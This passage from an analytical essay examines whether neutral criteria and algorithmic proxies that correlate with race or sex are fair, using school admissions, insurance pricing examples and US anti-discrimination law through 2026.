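| Hispanic students | 24% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
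| Students eligible for subsidised lunches | 26% | 25% | 24% | 34% |
| Average score | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 97.8 |

At Payton, the switch nearly halved the share of Black students without raising the average score. At Northside, it brought in more Hispanic and low-income students, but scores fell. The old quotas had done little to help Black applicants there because they mainly capped white enrolment, and Asian students took many of the other places.

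The tiers still favour Black and Hispanic students compared with using scores alone. They raise these students' share of the intake from 21% to about 37% at Payton and from 19% to about 35% at Northside. But Ellison and Pathak calculate that the schools could have reached the same racial mix with about a quarter of the loss in average scores by giving Black and Hispanic applicants bonus points directly.

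The difference arises because neighbourhood is an imprecise guide to race. Under the tier system, the schools admit some white and Asian students with fairly low scores who live in poor areas, and turn away some Black and Hispanic students with high scores who live in better-off ones. To reach a given share of minority students, the schools have to accept lower scores in the poorest tier, where most of the lowest-scoring students they admit are Black or Hispanic. The gap in scores between minority students and their classmates is therefore wider than it would be if the schools used race.

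The researchers improved the plan somewhat by reweighting the neighbourhood data and adding family income, measured by eligibility for subsidised lunches. More elaborate formulas built with machine learning added little. A formula that predicted race very accurately would raise a different problem. The economists Roland Fryer and Glenn Loury have argued that such a formula is not blind to race in any meaningful sense.

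A place at one of these schools may also benefit students less than it seems. In *Choice and Consequence*, Angrist, Pathak and Zarate (2023) compared applicants just above and just below the admission cut-offs. Among those whom the neighbourhood system favoured, attending a selective school did not improve reading scores and lowered maths scores. The results were similar for applicants whom the system was unlikely to favour. This counts against the explanation some critics of affirmative action would give, that the favoured students were placed in schools too demanding for them. Test scores do not measure other benefits, such as contacts and college admissions.

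### Percentage plans in Texas

Texas adopted a different criterion in 1997, after a federal court stopped its public universities from using race in admissions. The state guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class a place at any public university, though it later let its flagship campus in Austin limit the number it admitted this way. Because many Texas high schools are largely Black or Hispanic, admitting the top tenth from every school brings in more minority students than ranking applicants statewide by test scores would.

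The plan depends on segregation between high schools. If every school had the same racial mix, being in the top tenth of a class would reveal nothing about race beyond what grades already reveal. The plan also doesn't help a Black student who ranks just below the top tenth at a demanding school, whom a university could admit if it considered race directly. Families can also respond to the rule by changing schools. A 2013 study cited by Ellison and Pathak found that some Texas students did this to improve their class rank, but Ellison and Pathak found that such moves were rare in Chicago.

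Students who gained access to the Austin campus seem to have benefited. In *Winners and Losers?* (2023), Sandra Black, Jeffrey Denning and Jesse Rothstein studied students at high schools that had previously sent few people there. Top students from these schools became more likely to enrol in college and to graduate, and some evidence suggested that they later earned more. Students from other schools who lost access attended less selective colleges, but their graduation rates and earnings did not fall. The study does not measure the plan's effect on each racial group separately.

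### Who gains within the group?

A favourable proxy effect benefits people who have the feature, whether or not they belong to the group. In the reversed red car example, the 600 members of group A with red cars pay 15 less than they would if the insurer ignored colour. The other 400 pay 10 more, even though they cost just as little to insure. The 200 people in group B who drive red cars also get the discount.

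When a model uses more features, fewer people lose from the proxy effect. With the ten independent habits from the earlier example, each habit would now lower the price by 10, and group A's average price would fall to 110. Only members with three or fewer of the habits, about 5% of the group, would pay more than 130.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that race-neutral admissions criteria direct help to applicants who face real obstacles, whereas many beneficiaries of racial preferences are well off. A neighbourhood measure does exclude many prosperous minority families, but it also covers prosperous families in poor areas and misses poor families in prosperous ones. Ellison and Pathak found that in Chicago, a racial quota with a similar effect on scores would have admitted more low-income students than the neighbourhood tiers did. A preference based on each family's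 income would have reached these students more directly, though at Payton it would have admitted fewer Black and Hispanic students than a preference based on race.

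## Is a favourable proxy effect compensation or unfairness to others?

Suppose again that group A's members cost an insurer less than group B's and more often drive red cars. The insurer charges 115 a year for red cars and 140 for others, instead of 130 for everyone, and this discount favours group A on average. Suppose also that group A is poorer than group B because of past discrimination. Some people would call the discount a small repayment. Others would say it makes group B's drivers pay more because of their race, or that it simply reflects a better estimate of cost.

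### One rule for both directions

On the simplest view, selecting people by a proxy for race is wrong, whichever group gains. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a college that wants courageous students. A Native American applicant may have become courageous by overcoming discrimination, and the college can reward that courage as it would anyone else's. But a college that admitted Native Americans because it believed they were all courageous would be relying on a stereotype. Fagan thinks it makes no difference that the stereotype is flattering, because the college would still turn away more applicants from other groups.

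Neutral-looking criteria can harm a group as easily as help it. In another of Fagan's examples, a college admits fewer East Asian applicants by marking down the combination of high test scores and many hours of volunteering, which is typical of them. Somin and Wilcox (2025) take a similar position on government contracts in *Proxy Discrimination in Public Contracting*. They oppose replacing racial preferences with proxies and favour programmes that are "genuinely race-neutral".

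One option is to let a feature such as courage keep the weight it would have among people of the same race, and to object to the proxy effect whichever group it favours. Purging follows this rule, and in the red car example it would return every price to 130. A practical advantage is that nobody has to decide which groups are disadvantaged or how much anyone owes them.

The usual objection is that the groups are not in symmetrical positions. Kassam and Marino draw on the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that treating racism as individual prejudice makes it look symmetrical and hides the difference in power between groups. If many other employers also turn away Black applicants, one more rejection harms a Black applicant more than it harms a white applicant with several offers. But some white applicants have no other offers either, and a gain for someone else's group does not help them.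 This reply works well against a criterion that ignores people's circumstances, but less well against one that measures them, such as family income.

### Judging each person's risk

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue that decision-makers should often treat people who pose similar risks similarly, using the most accurate estimates of risk they can produce. On this view, it doesn't matter which group a feature favours, as long as it improves the estimates. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. A proxy for sex would correct part of that error.

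Insurers have a related principle called actuarial fairness. As Kassam and Marino describe it, a premium should match the losses the insurer expects from a customer, whatever causes the risk, so a correlation is enough to justify a higher price even if nobody can explain it.

The table applies this standard to the red car discount. The errors are each customer's price minus their expected cost.

| Customers | Number | Expected cost | Error if the insurer ignores colour | Error with the discount |
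|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, red car | 600 | 100 | +30 | +15 |
| Group A, other car | 400 | 100 | +30 | +40 |
| Group B, red car | 200 | 160 | −30 | −45 |
| Group B, other car | 800 | 160 | −30 | −20 |

The discount brings prices closer to costs for 1,400 customers and moves them further away for 600. By this standard, the 800 drivers in group B who pay 10 more have no complaint, because they still pay 20 less than they cost. The 400 members of group A who drive other colours have the best complaint, because they were already overpaying and the discount makes them overpay by more.

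The same reasoning would support using group membership itself, which would remove every error in the table. Corbett-Davies and Goel are willing to use protected attributes to make estimates more accurate. Someone who accepts the proxy but rejects the use of race needs another principle to explain the difference.

A deeper objection is that even perfectly accurate predictions can prolong an injustice. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, imagines a decision-maker who knows exactly which candidates would perform best. If society has denied some groups good opportunities, fewer of the best candidates will come from those groups, and choosing only the best will deny them more opportunities. Real predictions make this worse because members of a disadvantaged group who would do well often have less in common with other high performers.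 The group therefore makes up an even smaller share of the people predicted to succeed than of those who actually would.

People who value accuracy can reply that an accurate estimate doesn't determine the decision. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whom Eidelson cites, recommend that a decision-maker who cares about a group's share of places leave the prediction alone and set a different threshold for that group. The decision-maker then deliberately chooses how much to help the group, whereas the help from a proxy effect depends on whatever the correlations happen to be.

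### Adding to an earlier injustice

Hellman has argued in several papers that there is a moral reason not to compound an injustice. As Eidelson explains the idea, someone compounds an injustice by making its victim even worse off and taking the injustice, or its effects, as a reason for doing so. If childhood abuse predicts reoffending, a state that denies a prisoner early release because they were abused as a child compounds the injustice of the abuse. A life insurer that charges a woman more because she has suffered domestic violence compounds the injustice of that violence. Someone who opens a business near a competitor weakened by a robbery also makes a victim worse off, but they compound the injustice only if the robbery, or the competitor's weakness, was a reason for opening there.

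A strong enough benefit could outweigh this reason. Hellman (2021) observes in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that if organisations base more kinds of decision on more data, they may compound more injustice than they could before.

This argument treats adverse and favourable proxy effects differently. If discrimination has lowered Black borrowers' incomes, a lender that marks them down for features linked to those incomes makes the victims of that discrimination worse off, while a feature that raises their scores does not. But avoiding further harm isn't the same as repairing the original harm, so the argument counts against some adverse effects but doesn't show that favourable ones are compensation. It also doesn't cover adverse effects that don't stem from an injustice. For example, a minimum height for prison guards excludes more women than men because women are shorter on average,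 which is not the result of an injustice.

Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. The people in Hellman's examples are already badly off through no fault of their own, and many of us would hesitate to burden them further even if their trouble came from bad luck rather than injustice. Apart from this hesitation, he thinks only an impression remains that the insurer accepts domestic violence as an ordinary fact of business.

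His test case is a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates' qualifications. The generalisation holds only because of racial injustice, but she has suffered little of that injustice herself. The decision therefore compounds almost no injustice, yet it causes the same unease. The case is relevant to proxies because they rarely separate the members of a group who suffered an injustice from those who didn't. On Hellman's view, an adverse proxy effect would compound an injustice only for those who suffered it, though it would disadvantage the others just as much.

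### What a preference expresses

Hellman applies her test of what a practice expresses to a college that is not allowed to favour applicants by race. To admit more Black and Latino students, it instead favours applicants who would be the first in their family to graduate. She accepts that this criterion is a proxy for race in a descriptive sense, but she doesn't think the college's intention settles whether we should treat it like race. She concludes that the two criteria do not call for the same justification, because using race to admit people is much more likely to express contempt for those selected than using first-generation status is.

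Hellman's comparison concerns the people the preference helps, but by the same test the college does not seem to demean the people it passes over. Few applicants whose parents went to college would feel insulted by a preference for first-generation students. They may lose a place because of it, but that is not in itself demeaning.

Hellman treats ZIP codes in lending more strictly because people associate them with redlining, but people might also come to associate first-generation preferences with race if colleges openly adopted them to replace racial ones. Hellman could answer that an association with race isn't enough, since the practice would also have to demean someone. That is a good answer, but it makes her verdict depend on public attitudes, which could change while the admissions rule stayed the same.

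The expressive view gives no reason to condemn a discount for red paint, but it gives no reason to call it compensation either.

### Effects on inequality

Kassam and Marino judge an algorithm by its effect on society. They call it racially discriminatory if its use harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification. An adverse proxy effect can therefore be discriminatory even if every prediction is correct, while a favourable one that disadvantages a dominant group is not. They think using credit records in car insurance looks wrong on this view, because poorer people tend to have worse records and higher premiums make them poorer still. They answer the objection that a company should serve its shareholders by arguing that managers must also act morally.

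Eidelson reaches a similar position by considering what he calls patterned inequality, meaning inequality that follows a visible trait such as race. If employers expect members of a group to have fewer skills, its members have less reason to acquire them, and the expectation comes true. Social isolation and stigma make the problem worse. These harms would be just as serious if the pattern had arisen innocently, so the case for reducing it doesn't depend on who wronged whom. Eidelson therefore avoids the objection that US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia raised in 1995, when he rejected the idea of "either a creditor or a debtor race". Hellman agrees that such patterns are harmful, but denies that they fully explain our unease about algorithmic prediction.

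Someone who judges proxies by their effects can still object to a favourable one. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria and lends to more Black applicants. If many of them default and lose their homes, the group could end up worse off, and he would then prefer the stricter criteria. Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe, in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), also recommend looking at how an algorithm affects inequality, including within groups. The red car discount helps group A on average, but if the group's poorest members drive old grey cars, the discount benefits better-off members partly at the poorest members' expense.

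Kassam and Marino discuss a related dispute about criminal justice. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that wrongful or excessive punishment does more damage in Black communities than in white ones. For some crimes, he therefore proposes requiring a higher predicted risk before the authorities act against a Black suspect. Hellman objects that benefiting some members of a group cannot generally make up for unfairness to other members. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism.

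Hellman's objection applies equally to the red car discount, since the 400 overcharged members of group A get nothing from the discount the other 600 receive. Kassam and Marino don't deny this in their reply, but ask us to accept some unfairness between individuals for the sake of a more equal society. A public agency can perhaps ask for that more easily than an insurer, which would be asking one customer to pay for another's discount.

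### Is there a correct model to compare with?

To say that a favourable effect takes something from other people, we need to know what they would otherwise have had. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that there is often no definite answer. Model builders must choose the data, the outcome to predict and much else, and several models may perform equally well overall but give different predictions for the same person. Since none of them is the single correct model, someone who would have done better under another one can't necessarily claim a right to its result.

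In the red car example, group B drivers whose cars are not red pay 10 too much compared with a price that ignores car colour, and 20 too little compared with a price based on group membership.

Kim uses this argument to defend designers who take race into account to make a model less biased. On this view, a designer who replaces unrepresentative data or reconsiders a badly chosen outcome removes an arbitrary obstacle and does not discriminate against white people. Calling the change affirmative action would wrongly suggest that the earlier model had measured what people deserved.

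The argument is less convincing when a designer picks one of two equally good models only because it favours a particular group. The people who lose out may have had no right to the other model, but someone with no right to a job can still have a right not to be denied it because of their race. Kim doesn't defend every such strategy and expects some to be unlawful. The argument is strongest for changes that would make a model better even to someone who did not care which group gained.

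Kim also separates statistical bias from societal bias. A model has statistical bias if, for example, its data are unrepresentative or contain systematic errors. It reflects societal bias if it accurately reproduces a real difference, such as a higher default rate among Black borrowers whose earnings are lower because of discrimination at work. Kim leaves open whether relying on such accurate predictions is fair. "Compensating" can mean correcting either bias, but the two corrections need very different justifications.

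### Compensating for a measurement error

Suppose police arrest members of group A more readily than members of group B. Among people with two recorded arrests, 20% of group A and 30% of group B later commit another offence. If half of these people belong to each group, a model that uses only arrests will predict 25% for all of them, which is too high for group A.

Now suppose that 60% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of the city. A model that also uses addresses will predict 22.5% for people in the north and 26.7% for everyone else. Group A's average prediction falls to 24.2%, so using addresses corrects about a sixth of the error. This favourable proxy effect compensates, in one sense, for biased policing.

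Justifying the correction requires evidence that the records overstate group A's risk, but it doesn't require a theory of what society owes the group. An analyst can check the correction by comparing the predictions with what people later do, provided that the outcome is measured accurately. If the records count arrests instead of offences, group A will seem to reoffend more often than it does, and training could give the northern addresses an adverse weight instead of a favourable one.

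David Danks and Alex John London argue more generally in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) that one bias can sometimes offset another. They use "bias" neutrally to mean a departure from some standard, which may be statistical, legal or moral. An algorithm that departs from a statistical standard might correct for a flaw in its data, so that the system as a whole does what its users want. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Eidelson quotes, similarly argued that laws against sex discrimination make people use generalisations about men and women less than the evidence alone would justify, because people tend to exaggerate and overuse such generalisations.

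An offset that is correct on average can still be wrong for every individual. Suppose a test scores half of group A's members 10 points below their ability and measures the other half correctly. Adding 5 points to everyone's score in the group leaves the first half 5 points too low and the second half 5 points too high. If nobody can tell whose scores are too low, the offset still helps, because it cuts the average squared error from 50 to 25, but a better test would be fairer.

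A proxy spreads the correction still less evenly. In the arrest example, members of group B who live in the north also get lower scores, although the police never treated them unfairly. Members of group A who live elsewhere get higher scores than they would if the model ignored addresses.

### Compensating for a social wrong

For a favourable proxy effect to count as compensation, there must have been a social wrong, the people who benefit should be the ones who suffered it, and the benefit should be roughly in proportion to their loss. It also matters who is made worse off, since we normally expect compensation to come from whoever did the wrong or profited from it.

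The red car discount does badly on these tests, even if we assume that past discrimination costs every member of group A 20 a year. The 400 members who drive cars of other colours have suffered as much as the rest, but they pay more because of the discount. The discounts add up to 12,000 a year, and a quarter of this goes to red car owners in group B. A third of the money comes from those 400 members, whom the discount is supposed to compensate. Group A's net gain is 5,000 of the 20,000 it is owed.

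The size of the discount also depends on the difference in insurance costs between the groups, not on how much group A has lost through discrimination. Suppose discrimination forces more of group A to live beside busy roads, which the insurer doesn't record. This raises their insurance costs and shrinks the discount, which becomes a surcharge if they come to cost more than group B. An accidental proxy effect therefore tends to help a group least when a past wrong has most worsened the outcome the model predicts. The effect may still be accurate, and a poor group may be glad of it, but the insurer has not compensated the group for the wrong.

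A college that deliberately favours first-generation students can come closer to compensation, because it can choose a criterion connected to the wrong and decide how much weight to give it. If colleges once excluded Black students, that helps to explain why some of today's applicants have parents without degrees. But the preference also helps white applicants whose parents lack degrees for other reasons, and it misses Black applicants who have faced discrimination themselves but whose parents graduated. Nor is the benefit proportionate to the loss, since a college place is worth about as much to someone who lost a little as to someone who lost a lot.

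The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Eidelson cites, similarly argues that paying cash to every member of the disadvantaged group, or concentrating the money on the worst off, would serve rough compensatory justice better than affirmative action does. Eidelson adds that the worst off usually lack the borderline qualifications they would need to benefit from rules about whom employers exclude.

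The college can better defend its preference for students whose parents never went to college as a response to educational disadvantage than as repayment of a racial debt. These students have often had less help with their education, whatever their race, so their grades may understate what they can do. The preference then corrects a measurement error, or gives some priority to people who have had fewer advantages. Either way, it reaches the people it is meant for much more reliably than it reaches victims of racial discrimination. A college can use this defence only if it would keep the preference even with no effect on the racial mix of its students.

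### When the user finds out

The college chose its criterion because it knew about the link with race, whereas the insurer may not know why red cars predict lower costs. In a passage that Tschantz quotes from their 1997 law article, *Discrimination by Proxy*, Alexander and Cole ask whether this difference matters. They describe two schools. School C adopts a regional policy that serves its goals because region is correlated with race. School E uses an approach that also works because of a link with race, but the school doesn't know about the link.

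Alexander and Cole are confident that School E is not acting out of bias, since "its ignorance establishes innocence". They think the law forbids even the rational use of race because a complete ban also catches irrational prejudice, and because the open use of race reinforces negative attitudes. Neither reason applies while nobody has noticed the link, but they expect someone to notice it eventually. Once School E understands why its approach works, they see almost no moral difference between continuing it and School C adopting its policy in the first place. They are uncomfortable rewarding ignorance in this way, and leave open whether the approach might remain acceptable after the discovery.

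James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, whom Tschantz also quotes, point out that if employers are safe as long as they don't know how their models work, they have a reason not to look. The problem is worse with machine learning, because people usually don't know how a model works and finding out takes effort.

The puzzle is easier if we separate whether a practice is unfair from whether anyone is to blame for it. Finding out why red cars predict lower costs doesn't change anyone's price. If the discount is unfair to the 400 overcharged members of group A, it was unfair before anyone noticed. If accuracy or a reduction in inequality justifies the discount, it still does after the discovery. The discovery does change the insurer's responsibility, because the insurer can no longer say it didn't know. On Hellman's expressive view, the meaning of the practice might also change if the public learned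 about it. But only someone who thinks the intention is what makes the practice wrong has to say that the discovery itself makes a fair price unfair.

The insurer would also know the racial effect of dropping car colour from the model, which would raise the price for 600 members of group A and lower it for 800 members of group B. If it made the change because of which group gained, race would have influenced that decision as well. Alexander and Cole saw the same difficulty for governments, and warned that requiring them to ignore race and also act rationally would be "demanding the impossible". An insurer that knows about the link has to choose whether to keep the discount, and it can at least ask whether it would make the same choice if the discount favoured group B. If not, it needs to explain what makes group A's situation different.

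## How does the law treat proxies that harm and proxies that help?

American rules against intentional discrimination rarely apply to a proxy that a model learns in training, because they depend on why someone chose a feature. Under the same rules, a criterion that a college picks to admit more minority students is easier to challenge than a learned proxy. European law puts less weight on motive, but its strictest ban covers only features with a very close link to a protected attribute.

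### Feeney and the question of motive

In 1971 Helen Feeney, a civil servant in Massachusetts, earned the second-highest score on an exam for a state job. The state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, because it gave veterans lifetime priority. The armed forces excluded women from most positions at the time, and according to Hellman, 97.7% of veterans were men.

Feeney sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). The state's lawmakers must have known that the preference would keep many women out of good jobs. But the Court held that the preference was unconstitutional sex discrimination only if lawmakers had adopted it at least partly "because of" its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" that effect.

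The constitutional rule binds governments. Private employers and lenders are subject to statutes instead. But a disparate treatment claim under those statutes also usually requires proof of motive, unless the firm openly used the protected attribute.

Suppose a lender's model marks down certain postcodes, partly because of their link with race, but nobody at the lender chose the postcodes for their effect on Black applicants. If an auditor points out the effect and the lender keeps the model because it predicts default well, the lender is still acting in spite of the effect. Swisher calls the test "essentially useless" for algorithms because a statistical procedure has no intent. That is nearly right, but the people who build a model can have intent, as Swisher accepts. A bank that asks for a feature to keep out Black customers would still break the law. The Court in Feeney also allowed that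 foreseeable harm can be evidence of motive, though it is weak evidence when a practice has another obvious purpose, such as accurate prediction.

### Disparate impact and business necessity

Disparate impact law was the main American answer to this gap. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an electricity company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for all but its lowest-paid jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that they were unlawful whatever the company had intended. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment discrimination statute, in 1991.

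A disparate impact case has up to three stages. The applicant must first show that a particular practice burdens one group more than others. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a hiring rate for one group that is below 80% of another group's rate counts as evidence of disparate impact. For example, if an employer hires 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the second rate is 70% of the first. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer as well with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

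According to Swisher, the first stage is difficult when a model combines a hundred features, because there may be no single practice to blame. The 1991 statute partly addresses this by letting an applicant challenge a whole decision process if its elements cannot be separated.

Business necessity is probably a bigger obstacle, because training selects features for their usefulness. Fagan imagines a bank whose model predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, each of which explains half the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status, which lenders may not use, it explains all the variation and the other two features explain none. Those two features are pure proxies for divorce, but the bank can defend using them because reducing credit risk is a legitimate business need. It loses that defence only if someone finds a substitute, such as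 military service, which in Fagan's example predicts default equally well and has no connection with marital status.

Fagan's general rule is that decision-makers should remove proxies whenever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. Where it would reduce accuracy only slightly, he suggests that lawmakers could cap a model's total "proxy power". He would have plaintiffs search for alternatives, provided they can get the data, because defendants have little reason to look hard. That condition is hard to meet, since outsiders seldom get to test a lender's model.

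Disparate impact law also covers the whole difference in results, and the proxy effect may be a small part of that difference. An insurer that starts recording who lives beside a busy road may stop using car colour as a proxy and still make the disparity worse. Swisher proposes presuming discrimination whenever a model's classifications reveal more than a set amount about people's race, so that plaintiffs don't have to identify which feature is responsible. But this presumption would also apply to the insurer that recorded who lives beside a busy road.

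### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to "eliminate" disparate impact liability from their enforcement of civil rights law. National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then dropped its pending disparate impact cases. The Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

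The change to credit rules matters most for lenders' models. Since 1977 the federal rule on equal credit had referred to an "effects test", which the National Consumer Law Center shows was based on what Congress intended when it passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule removing the test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate impact. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments opposed it. The rule took effect on 21 July.

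On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Disparate impact claims have a firmer legal basis in housing, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them, as NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies, points out. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its disparate impact rules, and a later summary by Husch Blackwell lists the proposal as still pending. Repealing those rules would leave the Court's decision in place.

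In employment, the EEOC asked the Justice Department whether its reading of Title VII was constitutional. On 9 June, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, answered that it was not. The office mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid such results. It recommends treating a practice as a business necessity if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful". By that standard, almost any feature that improved a model's accuracy would pass.

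The opinion binds only the EEOC, and private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, as National Law Review notes. A group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed", according to Husch Blackwell. The conflict it describes already arose in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. Justice Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" that the Court would eventually have to settle, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

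### States that still reach proxies

Despite federal opposition, New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025, and New Jersey adopted detailed rules on it the same month (DCI Consulting, *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*). New Jersey's rules cover automated tools such as software that screens job applications (JD Supra, *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*). In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

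On 3 September, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rules. It argues that the surest way for lenders to comply is to take race into account, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association objects in particular to a provision under which an interest in diversity, or in better access for an underserved group, can by itself justify a practice with unequal effects. If the association describes the provision correctly, New Jersey explicitly treats proxies that help an underserved group differently from proxies that harm it. A lender could defend a feature because it helps the group, but would need some other reason for one that harms it. No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero reported it.

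Since 2021, a Colorado law aimed directly at proxies has barred insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on them, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other protected attributes. Such use is unfair if the data correlate with a protected attribute and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for a group, and that outcome exceeds what the insurer's losses and costs reasonably support.

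On a plain reading, the last condition means that Colorado's law is aimed at disparities that differences in cost don't justify. In the first numerical version of the red car example, group A pays 10 more than group B on average but costs 60 more to insure, so the insurer could argue that its losses more than justify the gap. In the version based on Kusner and colleagues' example, the two groups cost the same to insure and group A still pays about 12 more, which would be hard to defend. The law could allow a proxy effect that only brings a group's prices closer to its average cost.

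New York's insurance regulator issued guidance in July 2024 that follows the steps of disparate impact law. Under this guidance, an insurer that uses outside data or AI should check whether its prices or decisions burden a protected group disproportionately. If they do, the insurer should look for a lawful and fair explanation, and then for a less discriminatory way to reach the same goal. It should also be able to show that its data do not act as a proxy for a protected attribute.

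Colorado's broader AI law also covered employers and lenders. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement with more limited requirements, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The insurance law is a separate statute.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known American case about a trained model, Derek Mobley alleges, but has not yet proved, that screening software from the company Workday filtered out people like him. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used the software, and every one rejected him. Swisher notes that some rejections arrived at two in the morning.

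In 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims go ahead, and in 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims the plaintiffs had since added, as reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In one of the surviving claims, the plaintiffs allege that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Lin also held that California law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

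Workday says that the claims are false, that its software considers only qualifications and that it does not make hiring decisions. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed. No court has found that the software discriminates or uses a proxy.

Swisher cites two cases that concern race more directly. A 2025 complaint alleges that Sirius XM, a radio company, disproportionately excluded Black job applicants by using screening software that relied on applicants' colleges, work histories and ZIP codes. In 2023 a judge in Illinois let plaintiffs proceed with a claim that State Farm's tools for processing insurance claims produced racial disparities.

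### Students for Fair Admissions and neutral criteria

The leading case on proxies that help a disadvantaged group is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. According to Fagan's summary of the ruling, their programmes lacked measurable goals and an end point, relied on stereotypes and used race against some applicants. The majority reasoned that because places are limited, an advantage for one group is a disadvantage for another.

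A college may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it treats this as evidence about the individual. But the Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", so colleges may not use such essays to do what it had just forbidden.

The ruling left open whether a school may choose a neutral criterion because it expects the criterion to change the racial mix. Under Feeney, courts treat a neutral criterion like a racial one only if the motive for choosing it was connected with race. Hellman observes that existing law does not settle whether such a motive is enough.

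Two disputes over public high schools show this in practice. In 2020 Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, one of the most selective in the country, dropped its entrance exam. It reserved places for top students at every local middle school and gave some weight to disadvantages such as low family income. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. A group of parents sued, and in May 2023 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the school board. The majority found no intent to harm Asian American students and no disparate impact on them, because they made up about 49% of applicants and so still received offers at a higher rate than applicants overall.

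Boston's selective schools temporarily filled 80% of their places by ranking students within each ZIP code, starting with the poorest areas. Another appeals court upheld that plan in December 2023 on similar grounds.

The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, over dissents by Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas. Alito objected that the Virginia ruling would let a government deliberately hold back any group as long as the group still did better than others. That is a serious objection to how the lower court measured harm, though less so to its finding about intent. If a board cut a group's share from 73% to 54% out of hostility, it would be odd to excuse the board because the group had started so far ahead.

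### For and against deliberate neutral proxies

Hellman cites Brian Fitzpatrick's 2007 article on Michigan's universities for the case against using neutral criteria to increase diversity. For the opposite view, she cites two 2024 articles, one by Sonja Starr on selective public schools and one of her own.

The argument against allowing proxies that help a group is that the law should be consistent. A state may not exclude Black voters by race, nor may it choose a literacy test in order to exclude them. If a neutral rule can be unlawful because it was meant to reduce one group's share, it should also be unlawful when it was meant to raise another's. On this view, a good motive doesn't make the rule lawful, because the Supreme Court now scrutinises well-meant racial preferences as strictly as hostile ones.

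Defenders can reply that Feeney concerned rules adopted because of their *adverse* effects on a group, and that a school board that wants more Black students need not want fewer Asian ones. That distinction looks weak when the number of places is fixed, and the majority in the Harvard case rejected a similar one. A better argument is that judges have long told governments to try neutral means before racial ones, so it would be strange if the neutral means were just as unlawful. Even Scalia, a firm opponent of racial preferences, wrote that states could undo the effects of past discrimination in ways that did not classify people by race, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated this in the Harvard case.

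Using race also differs from favouring applicants whose parents lack degrees because only the first treats two applicants with the same record differently by race, whatever the college hopes the overall result will be. Critics would say that the veterans' preference also treated men and women with the same record alike, and nobody thinks it would have been lawful if Massachusetts had adopted it to keep women out.

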